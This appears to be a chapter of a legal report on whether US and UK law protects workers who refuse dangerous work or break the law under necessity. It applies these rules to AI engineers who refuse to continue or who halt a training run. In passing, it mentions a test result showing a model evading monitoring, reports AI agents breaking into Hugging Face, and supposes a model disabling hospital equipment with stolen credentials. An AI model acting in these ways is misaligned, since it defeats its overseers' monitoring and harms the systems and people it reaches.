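US law protects some refusals of lawful work, mostly when the danger is to the workers themselves. A technician may refuse to stand next to a malfunctioning robot, but a researcher who thinks a model will eventually hurt strangers usually has no right to refuse to work on it. The main exceptions are for employees in New York and for people who drive trucks, crew ships or work on railroads.

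### The wire screen at Whirlpool

Whirlpool made household appliances at a plant in Marion, Ohio, where overhead conveyors carried parts. Because parts sometimes fell, the company had hung a wire-mesh screen about 20 feet above the floor. Maintenance workers spent several hours a week on the screen, clearing fallen objects and replacing the paper that caught grease. They could usually stand on the iron frames that held the mesh, but sometimes had to step on the mesh itself.

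Several workers had fallen partway through the screen, and one had fallen to the floor and survived. In 1973 the company began installing heavier wire. On June 28, 1974, a maintenance worker fell to his death through a section that did not yet have it. Whirlpool made some repairs and banned staff from stepping on the mesh or the frames, requiring them to stand on raised platforms and use hooks instead. Replacing the old panels took much longer, and a quarter of the panels were still of the weakest mesh in early 1975, according to OSHRC's *Whirlpool Corp* (1979), a decision of the federal commission that hears disputes over safety citations.

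Two maintenance workers, Virgil Deemer and Thomas Cornwell, took their concerns to the maintenance superintendent on July 7. He disagreed with them but let them show their foreman the places that needed repair. They were not satisfied, and two days later they asked the plant's safety director how to reach the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the federal workplace-safety agency. He told them they "had better stop and think" but gave them the number, and Deemer called that day.

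On the night of July 10, the foreman walked on some of the frames himself and then told both men to do their usual work on a section of the old screen, despite the company's ban. They refused. Whirlpool sent them home without pay for the remaining six hours of the shift and put written reprimands in their files.

The Secretary of Labor sued Whirlpool under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, which forbids employers to punish workers for using "any right afforded by" the act. The act does not mention a right to refuse dangerous work. The Labor Department had added one by regulation, and the dispute was about whether it had the power to do so. The trial judge found that the men's fear was genuine and the danger real, but held the regulation invalid. An appeals court reversed him, and the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the regulation in *Whirlpool Corporation v. Marshall*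 (1980).

Justice Potter Stewart reasoned that the regulation served the act's main purpose of preventing deaths and serious injuries at work. The best argument against it was that Congress, when writing the act, had rejected one proposal to make employers pay workers who stayed away from a hazard and another to let the Labor Department shut down a plant in an emergency. Stewart answered that the regulation did neither. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor and the Supreme Court* (1981), employers do not have to pay workers for the time they refuse to work. The regulation lets workers keep away from the danger, but it does not let them order the company to fix it. By the same reasoning, it would not protect an engineer who halted a training run.

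### What a worker must show

The right is a narrow exception. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Exercise of any right afforded by the Act* (1977) starts from the rule that an employer may ordinarily discipline someone who refuses normal work because of an alleged hazard. To come within the exception, a worker must meet five conditions:

- The worker refuses in good faith.
- A reasonable person in the same position would conclude that there is a real danger of death or serious injury.
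- The worker has no reasonable alternative, such as doing the same task in a safer way.
- There is too little time to remove the danger through the usual enforcement channels, for example by asking OSHA to inspect.
- Where possible, the worker has asked the employer to correct the danger and the employer has not done so.

OSHA's investigators have sometimes applied these conditions too strictly. The head of the agency's whistleblower office told them in a memo, *Clarification of the Work Refusal Standard under 29 CFR 1977.12(b)(2)* (Garrahan, 2016), that the danger need not be imminent and that workers need not call OSHA if they have no time to. In one of her examples, a laborer refused an assignment to drive a forklift, saying he had never learned how, and the company fired him about ten minutes later. OSHA dismissed his complaint because he had not called the agency, without checking whether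 he could have. In fiscal year 2014, the agency closed 165 complaints because it considered the refusal unprotected.

Garrahan also reminded investigators that a worker who loses on the refusal may still win on another claim. Workers often complain about a hazard before they refuse the work, and the act protects the complaint separately.

Federal safety law can protect a worker who refuses a task that seems dangerous, such as using a machine that looks deadly, even if the danger turns out not to exist. The Teamsters union tells its members that a worker needs only reasonable grounds to believe in the danger. Section 1102.5(c) of the California Labor Code is stricter, because a worker who refuses an order that looks illegal generally has to be right that it is illegal. California's own safety provision, Section 6311 of the Labor Code, is also stricter than the federal regulation in one respect.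 The work must violate a safety law or standard as well as create a "real and apparent hazard" to the worker or to colleagues.

Neither rule covers danger to the public. The federal regulation concerns an employee who must choose between refusing a task and "subjecting himself to serious injury or death". That could help some staff at AI companies, such as a technician at Figure AI, who could probably refuse an order to work beside a faulty robot. But an engineer who trains a language model is in no more physical danger than any other office worker.

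The fourth condition fits AI badly for another reason. It assumes that an inspector could deal with the hazard if there were time to call one. A training run can last for weeks, which leaves plenty of time to call OSHA, but OSHA regulates dangers to employees and could do little about a model that might harm other people.

The remedy is weak too. A worker has only 30 days to complain to OSHA, and only the Secretary of Labor can bring the lawsuit. If the agency decides not to sue, the worker has no claim under this act.

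### Walking out together

Workers who refuse as a group can rely on the National Labor Relations Act, which protects "concerted activities" for "mutual aid or protection" whether or not the workers have a union. The Act doesn't require them to show that their refusal was reasonable.

The leading case began in a Baltimore machine shop on January 5, 1959. The main furnace had broken down overnight, and the temperature outside started the day at 11 degrees Fahrenheit. The foreman saw the machinists huddling together and said that if they "had any guts at all" they would go home. Seven of the eight did, and the company fired them for leaving without permission.

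In *National Labor Relations Board v. Washington Aluminum Co* (1962), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled for the machinists who had walked out. The company was already trying to repair the furnace, so the walkout may have been unnecessary. Justice Hugo Black wrote that this did not matter, because a labor dispute can exist whether or not the workers' decision to act together was wise. The Court also rejected the company's argument that the machinists had broken its rule against leaving without permission, since an employer could otherwise use such a rule to forbid any walkout.

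Workers get this protection only if the dispute concerns their own terms or conditions of employment. Ten AI researchers who walk out because their laboratory is full of fumes are protected even if the fumes are harmless. If they walk out because their model may help someone build a weapon, they are probably not protected, however good their evidence. A walkout over understaffing on the safety team would be harder to decide, because workload is a working condition but the company would argue that the dispute was really about the product.

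The act also does not protect some methods of protest. Justice Black listed those that are unlawful, violent or in breach of contract, and those that are "indefensible" because they are needlessly disloyal to the employer. Another limit matters more to AI researchers, who will often want to keep working and refuse only one project, whereas the machinists stopped work completely. The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), which enforces the act, has generally treated staying at work but choosing which tasks to do as a partial strike, which the act does not protect.

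### Refusing alone under a union contract

James Brown hauled garbage in Detroit for City Disposal. One Saturday in May 1979, he saw a colleague struggle with the brakes of truck No. 244, which nearly hit Brown's truck. On Monday Brown's truck broke down, and a supervisor told him to drive No. 244 instead. He refused. A second supervisor said that half the trucks had problems. Brown asked whether the supervisor was going to "put the garbage ahead of the safety of the men", and the company then fired him.

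The union contract covering Brown, a driver, said that the company would not require drivers to use unsafe vehicles, but he did not mention it when he refused to drive. The U.S. Supreme Court's *National Labor Relations Board v. City Disposal Systems Inc* (1984) held that his refusal could count as concerted activity even though he had acted alone. Workers had won the contract by acting together, so a driver who relied on it was continuing their effort. He needed only an honest and reasonable belief that the contract allowed him to refuse.

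City Disposal argued that the contract excused drivers only if a truck really was unsafe. The five-to-four majority said this affected whether the law protected Brown's refusal, not whether the refusal was concerted, and left the lower court to decide it. A union that wants to protect workers who make reasonable mistakes about danger should therefore say so in the contract.

Few AI engineers in the United States have a union contract, and an employee who refuses work alone without one is usually not protected. Kenneth Prill, another truck driver, was fired after complaining about safety and refusing to drive an unsafe truck that he had reported to a state agency in Tennessee. A judge ruled in his favor, but the NLRB rejected that decision in 1984, holding that an employee who acts alone and only on his own behalf is not engaged in concerted activity. Brown faced much the same danger as Prill,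 but his refusal was protected because he had a union contract.

### When a union has promised not to strike

A union contract can also take away the right to walk out, because unions often promise not to strike while the contract is in force. Section 502 of the Labor Management Relations Act makes an exception for employees who stop work "in good faith because of abnormally dangerous conditions".

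Miners in Pennsylvania relied on this exception after a ventilation structure collapsed in April 1971 and cut the airflow in part of their mine to less than half its normal rate. Lower airflow lets explosive gas build up. Three foremen had nonetheless recorded normal readings that morning. The company suspended them but later brought two back while they still faced criminal charges for falsifying the records. The miners went on strike, saying they were not safe with those foremen in the mine.

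An appeals court sided with the miners because their fear was honest. The U.S. Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Gateway Coal Co. v. Mine Workers* (1974), holding that a union relying on Section 502 must present "ascertainable, objective evidence" of an abnormally dangerous condition. The majority doubted that the false records were enough, since they gave a reason to distrust two supervisors but showed no specific hazard still present in the mine. The Court reasoned that if an honest fear were sufficient, any employee could walk out over a colleague who might one day make a mistake.

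Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that the miners had more than a vague fear. The foremen had skipped a safety check that protected everyone underground, had invented the results, and did not contest the charges. He seems right that falsified safety checks are objective evidence of danger. But the trial judge had already ordered the company to suspend both men until an arbitrator decided the dispute, so the miners faced no immediate risk from the foremen.

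Similarly, AI staff who discovered that their managers had altered a safety test could prove dishonesty, but would still need evidence that it made their own workplace dangerous.

### Which AI staff labor law leaves out

The National Labor Relations Act covers most engineers and researchers at private companies, but it excludes supervisors. A supervisor is someone with authority to use independent judgment in hiring, firing, disciplining, assigning or directing other employees, or in effectively recommending such decisions. Congress excluded supervisors in 1947, largely because it thought employers were entitled to the loyalty of the people who managed their staff. Courts also exclude managers who help set company policy, and the act excludes independent contractors and government employees.

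A senior researcher who runs only their own experiments is probably covered, whatever their title, but a team leader who assigns work and decides who is promoted probably is not. The exclusions therefore affect many of the people who know most about a project. A team leader may see the results of every test, but only a junior colleague who sees one of them could join a protected walkout. The OSHA regulation has no such exclusion, so a supervisor may refuse to enter a dangerous room.

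### Transport workers may refuse to endanger the public

Congress has given more protection to workers whose jobs can put the public's lives at risk. The *Surface Transportation Assistance Act (STAA)* lets truck drivers refuse to drive if driving would violate a federal safety rule. Even without a violation, they may refuse if the vehicle is in a dangerous condition and they reasonably fear that they or a member of the public will be seriously hurt.

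A Labor Department case shows why the second ground matters. Drivers refused to haul containers loaded with empty space at the rear and too much weight over the drive axles. They failed on the first ground because they could not prove that the loads broke a federal weight rule. They succeeded on the second with much the same evidence, because the loading created a real danger of an accident that could injure them or others.

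OSHA, which investigates these complaints, has also applied the act to bad weather. In 2019 it ordered Freight Rite to reinstate a driver who had refused to take a truck onto hazardous roads. According to ISHN's *Company must reinstate trucker fired for refusing to drive in bad weather* (2019), he had told managers he feared for himself and the general public. The act mentions the condition of the vehicle but not the road, so OSHA may have read it broadly, although a separate federal rule requires truck drivers to stop when conditions become dangerous enough.

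Truck drivers have better remedies than Deemer and Cornwell did. They have 180 days to complain and can take the case to federal court if the Labor Department has not decided it within 210 days. They can win reinstatement, back pay and up to $250,000 in punitive damages. A reinstatement order takes effect while the company contests it.

The U.S. Code's *Seaman's Protection Act* lets a seaman refuse any duty that he reasonably expects to cause serious injury to himself, other seamen or the public. It is broader in one way than the protection for truck drivers, whose fear must come from the state of the vehicle. A seaman's fear can come from the order itself, such as an instruction to sail into a storm.

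Rail workers have a stricter rule under the *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*. Unusually, it lets employees responsible for inspecting or repairing track, structures or safety-related equipment refuse "to authorize the use" of any they believe are hazardous. The Act protects such a refusal only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury, with no time to remove the danger without refusing (U.S. Code, 2017). The closest equivalent at an AI company is an employee who must approve a model before its release.

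| Rule | Belief | Imminence | Notice to the employer | Whose safety counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OSHA regulation | Good faith, and a reasonable person would see a real danger of death or serious injury | Too urgent for normal enforcement | Must seek correction where possible | The worker's |
| Truck drivers | A reasonable person would see a real danger of accident, injury or serious harm to health | Not required | Must have sought correction without success | The worker's or the public's |
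| Seamen | A reasonable person would see a real danger of injury or serious harm to health | Not required | Must have sought correction without success | The worker's, other seamen's or the public's |
| Rail workers | Good faith, and a reasonable person would see a danger of death or serious injury | Required | Must notify the railroad where possible | Not specified |

All four rules protect a worker who is reasonably mistaken about the danger. They also require the worker to raise the problem first, at least where possible, which gives the employer a chance to fix it or explain why the worker is wrong.

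The truck drivers' act already covers a small part of the AI industry. A safety driver who refuses to take out a self-driving truck because its software is faulty could probably use the act, since software is part of the vehicle's condition. But the act protects only refusals "to operate a vehicle", so it probably would not protect a programmer at the same company who refuses to install that software.

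### Serious and imminent danger in Britain

*Dangerous workplaces*, a guide by the law firm Irwin Mitchell, explains that Section 100 of Britain's Employment Rights Act 1996 makes it automatically unfair to dismiss an employee for leaving or refusing to return to the workplace because of a danger. The employee must reasonably believe that the danger is serious and imminent and that they cannot be expected to avert it. The section also covers an employee who takes "appropriate steps" to protect themselves or others from such a danger. Both rights apply from the first day of employment. Section 44 adds similar protection against lesser penalties, such as a pay cut.

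A reasonable mistake about the danger is enough for protection here too. TLT's *Danger all around* gives the example of an employee who leaves because gas is escaping from a machine. The employee may still have a claim if the gas proves harmless.

Darren Rodgers tested the limits of these rights during the COVID-19 pandemic. He operated a laser cutter in a large warehouse in Leeds and could keep his distance from colleagues during most tasks. Birketts' *COVID-19 Court of Appeal decision on automatic unfair dismissal* recounts that his employer had hired an outside consultant to assess the risks and told staff that it was taking precautions. Rodgers still stayed away from work because he was concerned for his children, and he lost his job.

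The claimant in *Rodgers v Leeds Laser Cutting Limited* (2022) lost at every level, up to the Court of Appeal. The judges accepted that he was genuinely worried about the virus. But Capsticks' *The Court of Appeal has made its first decision* explains that this did not amount to a reasonable belief in a serious and imminent danger that prevented him from returning to work. The law firm DAC Beachcroft adds that a general danger such as a pandemic can qualify, but only if the employee reasonably believes it is present in the workplace.

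An AI researcher in London would find the right to protect "others" more useful than the right to leave. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef refused to cook chicken that he considered unfit to eat, and an appeal tribunal interpreted "others" to include the public. A researcher who refused to release a dangerous model could make the same argument, but would have to show that the danger was imminent and, after *Rodgers*, that it arose at the workplace. The workplace requirement would be harder to meet than in the chef's case if the model ran on servers elsewhere.

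"Appropriate steps" might even include halting a training run, which none of the American rules on refusal would protect. But Section 100 also gives employers a defense, under which a researcher's dismissal is not automatically unfair if the step was so negligent that a reasonable employer might have dismissed someone for taking it.

### The engineer who refuses to continue

Suppose the engineer in the running example refuses to keep training the model, even though continuing would not violate any law or binding safety framework. The engineer has shown the manager the test result, and the manager has said to proceed. The engineer works in an office in San Francisco.

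The OSHA regulation doesn't apply, because the engineer is in no physical danger. Labor law doesn't protect an engineer who refuses alone and without a union contract. Persuading colleagues to join would probably not be enough, since the dispute is about the model rather than their working conditions. Section 1102.5(c) covers only refusals to take part in a violation of the law. For a *Tameny* claim, the engineer has no more public policy to cite than Grace Pierce did when she refused to work on a disputed drug.

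If Congress had extended the seamen's rule to AI developers, the engineer would have a credible case. The manager's reply would satisfy the notice requirement, and the danger would not have to be imminent. The dispute would be about whether a reasonable person would see a real danger of injury from continuing, which is hard to settle when an equally qualified colleague thinks the test is faulty. The company could also argue that training hurts nobody and that any danger begins with release. The rail workers' rule would help less because it requires imminent danger, though it might protect someone who refused to approve the model just before its release.

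An engineer in the company's New York office already has a similar right. Section 740 of New York's Labor Law lets employees refuse to take part in any practice they may report, including lawful work they reasonably believe endangers the public. The engineer would still have to show that the danger was specific, and a general fear of advanced AI would not be enough.

SB 53 covers disclosures but not refusals, so it does not give Californians the same protection. If the San Francisco engineer is a covered employee with reasonable cause to fear a catastrophe, the company may not fire them for warning the Attorney General that the model could kill more than 50 people. It may still order them to keep training the model, and may fire them if they refuse.

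## Does necessity excuse breaking the law to stop an AI danger?

An engineer who halts a training run without permission, rather than refusing to work on it, could face a criminal charge. The engineer could raise the necessity defense, arguing that breaking the law prevented a greater harm. This defense seldom succeeds. American courts have repeatedly refused it to protesters, and it did not help the first person jailed for protesting against AI. An engineer who stopped an attack already under way would have a better case, but an acquittal would not protect the engineer from being fired.

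### What the accused must show

Lawyers often explain the necessity defense with the example of a hiker who breaks into an empty cabin to survive a blizzard. The hiker damages someone's property, but saving a life matters more than a broken lock, and nobody could have given permission in time.

No federal statute sets out a general necessity defense, so federal judges have developed their own. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, requires the accused to show that they chose the lesser of two evils, acted to prevent imminent harm, reasonably expected their act to prevent that harm directly, and had no legal alternative.

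The Model Penal Code, a 1962 model statute that many states have drawn on, is looser. Section 3.02 justifies conduct that a person believes is necessary to avoid a harm, provided that harm really is greater than the one the criminal law was meant to prevent. It does not separately require the harm to be imminent, though it is harder to believe that breaking the law today is necessary if the harm is years away.

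California has not adopted the code. Under its standard jury instruction, CALCRIM 3403, the accused must prove six things, each of them more likely than not:

- they acted in an emergency to prevent significant bodily harm or evil to themselves or someone else;
- they had no adequate legal alternative;
- their act did not create a greater danger than the one it avoided;
- they actually believed the act was necessary;
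- a reasonable person would have believed so too;
- they did not substantially contribute to the emergency.

Under all three versions, a mistake about facts is less likely to defeat the defense than a mistake about values. A hiker who reasonably expects the blizzard to last all night can keep the defense even if the storm clears in ten minutes, but a hiker loses it by acting on a sincere belief that a dog's life is worth more than a stranger's.

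| Issue | Federal law (Ninth Circuit) | Model Penal Code | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would the act prevent the harm? | Reasonable belief | Honest belief, but a careless mistake defeats the defense to crimes of carelessness | Honest and reasonable belief |
| Was the harm avoided the greater one? | Objective | Objective | Objective |
| How close was the harm? | Imminent | No separate rule | An emergency |
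| Were there legal alternatives? | None | No separate rule | None that were adequate |
| Had the legislature already made the choice? | If so, no defense | If so, no defense | If so, no defense |

The accused may never get to argue necessity to a jury. A judge can refuse to instruct the jury on the defense after finding too little evidence for any one element, even if the evidence for the others is strong.

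### How federal courts narrowed the defense

In *United States v. Bailey* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed judges to keep a necessity defense from the jury when the evidence for it is insufficient. Clifford Bailey and three other prisoners had escaped from the District of Columbia's jail and stayed free for between one and three and a half months. They described fires, beatings and death threats inside. The Court held that the defense fails if the defendant had a reasonable legal alternative, and that an escaped prisoner must also make a genuine effort to surrender once the immediate danger has passed. The men had not shown such an effort, so the jury did not need to consider conditions in the jail. By the same reasoning, an engineer who stopped a run in an emergency would have to hand the matter to someone with authority as soon as possible. Locking colleagues out of the system for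 a week would be much harder to excuse.

In *United States v. Schoon* (1991), the Ninth Circuit held that necessity can never excuse indirect civil disobedience, which means breaking a law one does not object to in order to protest a policy made elsewhere. Gregory Schoon and others had entered a tax office in Tucson, Arizona, and splashed fake blood around it to protest American aid to El Salvador. The court reasoned that a lawful policy does not count as a harm, that blocking a tax office cannot end the policy, and that people can always petition Congress instead.

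That last reason is too broad, because petitioning Congress is always possible but isn't always quick enough to prevent a harm. The point about causation is stronger, because the protest could work only by persuading somebody else to act, whereas breaking the lock saves the hiker directly.

In the third case, *United States v. Oakland Cannabis Buyers' Cooperative* (2001), a cooperative that supplied marijuana to seriously ill patients, as California's voters had allowed, argued that medical necessity excused its breach of federal law. The Supreme Court disagreed because Congress had already decided that marijuana had no accepted medical use. Justice Clarence Thomas also questioned whether federal courts may recognize any necessity defense that a statute doesn't mention. Three justices objected that the Court didn't need to raise that question.

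Congress has made no comparable decision that risky training runs must continue, so *Oakland Cannabis* would probably not bar an engineer's defense by itself. But California courts apply a similar rule. LexPlug's *People v. Youngblood* summarizes a 2001 case about a woman who kept 92 cats in a 7.5-by-11-foot trailer. She could not claim necessity, because state law already dealt comprehensively with the harm she said she was preventing. A prosecutor could argue that SB 53 is similarly comprehensive, and that lawmakers chose to have staff report catastrophic risks and gave them no power to stop the work. The engineer could reply that SB 53 deals mainly with transparency and leaves open what anyone should do in an emergency. The engineer's argument seems stronger, but SB 53 would still weaken the defense, because reporting could count as a legal alternative to breaking the law.

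### The climate cases

Climate activists have had more success in Washington State, whose version of the defense does not expressly require imminence. In October 2016 Kenneth Ward cut a padlock at a pipeline site and closed a valve, stopping the flow of oil from Canada. The trial judge would not let him argue necessity, and a jury convicted him of burglary. In *State v. Ward* (2019), the Washington Court of Appeals reversed the conviction. Ward had offered evidence about the danger of climate change and his decades of mostly unsuccessful lawful campaigning. The court held that a jury should decide whether his beliefs were reasonable.

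Unlike Schoon's group, Ward physically stopped what he considered harmful, as an engineer would by halting a training run.

Washington's Supreme Court limited the necessity defense two years later in *State ex rel. Haskell v. Spokane County District Court* (2021). George Taylor, a Lutheran pastor, had stood on railroad tracks in Spokane to protest against trains carrying coal and oil. The court held that he could not use the defense because he had reasonable legal alternatives, which remained available even though they had not produced the change he wanted. Activists in Washington can therefore no longer rely on a long record of failed lobbying to show that they had no legal alternative.

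British courts have been no more willing to accept such defences. In *R v. Jones* (2006), protesters who had entered a British air base before the Iraq war relied mainly on a statute that permits reasonable force to prevent a crime. They argued that the war was a crime of aggression. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that aggression was a crime under international law but not under English law, so the statute did not protect them. Training an AI model is not a crime under English law either, so an engineer in London who broke the law to stop it would have the same difficulty.

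Defendants may not be helped even by the prosecution's agreement that a danger is real. In *Rosa Hicks & Ors v R* (2026), members of the climate group Just Stop Oil asked the Court of Appeal to overturn their convictions for a plan to disrupt Heathrow Airport. Some complained that the trial judge had implied that the climate emergency was a matter of opinion, although the prosecution had agreed facts describing it as an existential threat. The prosecution answered that this was barely relevant, since the jury had to decide whether the defendants had agreed to cause a public nuisance. The judges found the complaint unarguable. The case was not decided on necessity, but it shows that the size of a danger may matter little to a court when the charge concerns something else.

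### California's ruling on animal rescuers

California's most important recent decision is *People v. Hsiung*, issued on April 30, 2026. Wayne Hsiung co-founded Direct Action Everywhere, a group whose members enter farms without permission and remove animals they believe are suffering. A Sonoma County jury had convicted him in 2023 over entries to a chicken farm and a duck farm.

Simpson (2026), in *California Court of Appeal Rejects “Necessity Defense” in Animal Rights Trespass Case*, explains that the court required an emergency, a threat of physical harm and no legal alternative. The defendant Hsiung's preparations counted against him. The activists had consulted lawyers, hired a veterinarian to review footage and trained teams for the rescues, and both entries took place around the time of an animal rights conference. The court also noted that state law lets private citizens complain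 about animal cruelty and obtain official action, and it found no evidence that Hsiung had tried this.

Hsiung had partial success with a different argument. Two of his charges, conspiracy and trespass with intent to interfere with a business, required specific intent, meaning a particular purpose beyond the act itself. The court held that an honest but mistaken belief that necessity made the trespass lawful could negate that intent. A law professor and a former prosecutor had told Hsiung that his plan was legal, and the court found that the trial judge should have let the jury consider a mistake-of-law defense. It reversed those two convictions but upheld a third, for refusing to leave private property, an offense that requires no such intent.

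For some charges, then, an honest belief that the act was legal can defeat the charge even when a reasonable belief in a danger cannot. Daily Journal's *Can you trespass to save a chicken* reports that California's attorney general and Hsiung both asked the state's Supreme Court to review the decision. The attorney general argues that it confuses necessity with mistake of law. That criticism has some force, since a defendant whose necessity defense fails can use much the same story to claim a mistake of law. But the mistake-of-law argument is narrower, because it concerns what the defendant thought the law allowed. Simpson also expects that a legal opinion written to please an activist will not be good evidence of honest reliance.

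### The blockade of OpenAI

Wynd Kaufmyn, who taught engineering at City College of San Francisco for 40 years, is an organizer of Stop AI, a group that wants a permanent ban on developing advanced AI. On February 22, 2025, she and other members blockaded OpenAI's headquarters. KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group’s Criminal Trial* reports that another member, Guido Reichstadter, invoked a "right of necessity" to stop "an imminent threat to our lives" before he chained the front doors shut. Kaufmyn and the others sat in front of the doors. According to the San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering with Business After Chaining Doors*, police told the group that they could continue if they moved a few feet to the public sidewalk, but they refused.

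Kaufmyn planned to argue necessity at trial. In November 2025 the defense team subpoenaed Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apparently to get his testimony about the risk of extinction. Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ* (2026) reports that the court quashed the subpoena that December, though Kaufmyn still hoped to reissue it if the judge allowed the necessity defense.

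In June 2026 the jury convicted her of four misdemeanors: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly and refusing to disperse. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reports her lawyer as saying that Judge Michael Begert then dismissed the first of these because of the First Amendment. Begert sentenced her to 14 days in jail, seven of which she had to serve, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

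The published accounts do not make clear how Begert ruled on necessity. Stuart Russell, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, testified as an expert for the defendant, which suggests that the jury heard something about the danger. The subheading of ynet's *הראשונה בעולם": בת 69 מחתה נגד בינה מלאכותית* (2026), an Israeli news report, states that her fear did not persuade the jury that breaking the law was justified. Neither fact establishes that Begert instructed the jurors on necessity. KQED's *Golden Gate Bridge Gaza Protesters* (2026) reports that Judge Teresa Caffese, in the same court, declined to give a necessity instruction at the trial of seven people accused of blocking the bridge, though the jury still deadlocked on a felony conspiracy charge.

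Kaufmyn's lawyer said she would challenge the stay-away order. No one appears to have appealed the conviction, and California normally allows only 30 days to file an appeal in a misdemeanor case. The trial therefore set no precedent on whether a fear of AI can support the defense.

The case would have been difficult to win in any event. Russell's testimony might have helped to show that Kaufmyn's fear was reasonable, and nobody seems to doubt that it was sincere. It would have been harder to show that the danger was imminent. At a press conference before a court hearing in November 2025, she said she saw a credible risk of extinction "within the next one to three years", which is a long time for a court deciding whether there was an emergency.

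Causation was weaker still, because the blockade took place on a Saturday, when the offices were closed, and a chain on an office door doesn't stop computers in a data center. *Can AI tolerate a disruptive democracy?* (Holdo, 2026), a sympathetic account, reports that she wanted to "sound the alarm". That is a reason to protest, but an alarm averts harm only if other people respond. The explanation she gave from jail, in Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, also covered surveillance, job losses and the use of AI in Gaza, none of which one blockade could prevent.

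She also had legal alternatives, such as protesting on the sidewalk. Stop AI has since turned its attention to City Hall because, in Kaufmyn's words, legislators are "the ones that need to stop those companies". A prosecutor could use that statement to argue that appealing to legislators was a legal alternative.

### Where an employee would be better placed

An engineer inside the company could overcome some of these problems. An engineer who halts a training run stops it directly, without having to persuade anybody. The engineer may also have specific evidence, such as a test result or a log of the model's activity, while a protester has to rely on public warnings. And an employee can discover a danger suddenly and respond within minutes, without the weeks of planning that hurt Hsiung's case.

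The harm done could also be smaller. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a halted run can usually resume from the last copy. If a jury believed there was a threat to people's lives, it might readily accept that losing some computing time was the lesser evil.

But an employee has more legal alternatives than a protester, such as going to a manager or, often, a safety committee. A prosecutor could also invoke the last element of California's instruction, arguing that the engineer substantially contributed to the emergency by helping to train the model. Applied strictly, that argument would deny the defense to nearly everyone able to stop a dangerous run. A court might sensibly limit it to engineers who had behaved recklessly or ignored earlier warnings, but no court appears to have considered the question for AI.

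### The engineer who halts the run

If the engineer in the running example stops the training run after the manager has said to proceed, the most likely state charge is knowingly disrupting computer services without permission, under Section 502 of California's Penal Code. The maximum sentence is three years in prison.

An exception in Section 502 could matter more than necessity. It protects acts within the scope of a person's lawful employment, meaning acts reasonably necessary to perform their assigned work. An engineer whose duties include stopping faulty runs could argue that stopping this one was part of the job. The manager's instruction to proceed makes that argument much weaker.

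Federal prosecutors could use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which makes it a crime to intentionally damage a computer without authorization by sending it a command. "Damage" includes making a program or system unavailable. Employees who are allowed to use a system can still be convicted of damaging it. In *United States v. Thomas* (2017), a federal appeals court in New Orleans upheld the conviction of an IT manager who had access to his employer's systems for his job and sabotaged them before quitting. The crime can be a felony, with a maximum sentence of ten years in prison, if the loss reaches $5,000 within a year. If a company rents 10,000 chips at $2 an hour each, 15 idle minutes cost $5,000.

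Hsiung's mistake-of-law argument would probably not help against either charge. The crime of "knowingly" disrupting a service doesn't require a further purpose. The federal crime requires intent to cause damage, but an engineer who meant to stop the run had that intent, whatever they thought the law allowed. An honest belief that the company had authorized the shutdown would help more, because both crimes require that the person lacked permission.

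The engineer's chances of successfully arguing necessity depend on what the evidence shows. The table compares the disputed test result with a case in which the engineer sees the model using stolen credentials to disable hospital equipment, and nobody with authority to stop it answers the phone.

| Element in California | Disputed test result | Attack on a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency and serious harm | Weak: evading monitoring hurts nobody by itself | Strong |
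| No adequate legal alternative | Weak: the run will last for weeks | Strong, if the engineer really tried to reach someone |
| No greater danger created | Probably met, if the run can resume | Met, unless the shutdown itself endangers patients |
| Actual belief | Met | Met |
| Reasonable belief | Uncertain: an equally qualified colleague thinks the test is faulty | Strong |
| No substantial contribution | Uncertain | Uncertain |

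The attack on the hospital is hypothetical, but OpenAI's agents did break into Hugging Face. An engineer who had cut off those agents would have had good evidence of imminence and causation. A threat of physical harm would have been harder to show, since Hugging Face hosts software. The words "or evil" in the jury instruction might cover other kinds of serious harm. Harvard Law School's *DxE Amicus Brief* argues for reading that phrase broadly enough to protect animals, but the court in *Hsiung* still described the defense as requiring a threat of physical harm.

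Repeating the disputed test and consulting the skeptical colleague would make the engineer's belief more reasonable. But these checks would take days, and a prosecutor would point out that someone with days to check a result had time to report it.

### Why reporting channels weaken the defense

Laws that protect whistleblowers make necessity harder to prove, because each protected channel is a legal alternative to breaking the law. If a safety researcher halts a run without first using SB 53's internal channel or going to the state Attorney General, the prosecutor can argue that the researcher had a legal alternative, as the court did about Hsiung's unused right to complain.

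The researcher's best reply is that an alternative must be adequate, meaning it can work in time. The internal channel provides monthly updates, which don't help if the danger is an hour away. SB 53 lets the Attorney General seek fines but does not expressly let anyone order a training run to stop. It requires a developer that discovers an incident posing an imminent risk of death or serious injury to tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, but the developer makes that disclosure, and a manager who thinks the test is faulty won't make it.

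Courts would probably distinguish a channel that is too slow from one that produces an unwelcome answer. If the Attorney General's staff examine the result and decide not to act, the researcher has used a legal alternative, and *Haskell* suggests that their refusal doesn't make it inadequate. Silence from every official while the danger grows would be better evidence that the alternative was inadequate, but only if the researcher had told them how urgent the danger was.

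An employee outside the safety team may have no protection for reporting a danger that breaks no law. That employee could argue that reporting was not a real alternative because they would have lost their job. This argument would probably fail, because the necessity defense depends on whether a report could have prevented the harm, not on whether it was safe to make.

A developer could remove most of this uncertainty for its engineers by authorizing them in writing to pause a run, pending review, when they see specified warning signs. An engineer who used that authority as intended would be acting with permission, so neither computer-misuse charge would apply.

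## What protects civilian government staff?

Federal employees in the United States may report a danger that breaks no law, a right that many private-sector workers lack. If the information isn't secret, they may give it to a reporter. They may refuse an order only if it would require them to break the law. Both rights depend on enforcement bodies that have lost much of their independence since 2025. Staff on secret programs must use official channels and risk prison if they go to the press.

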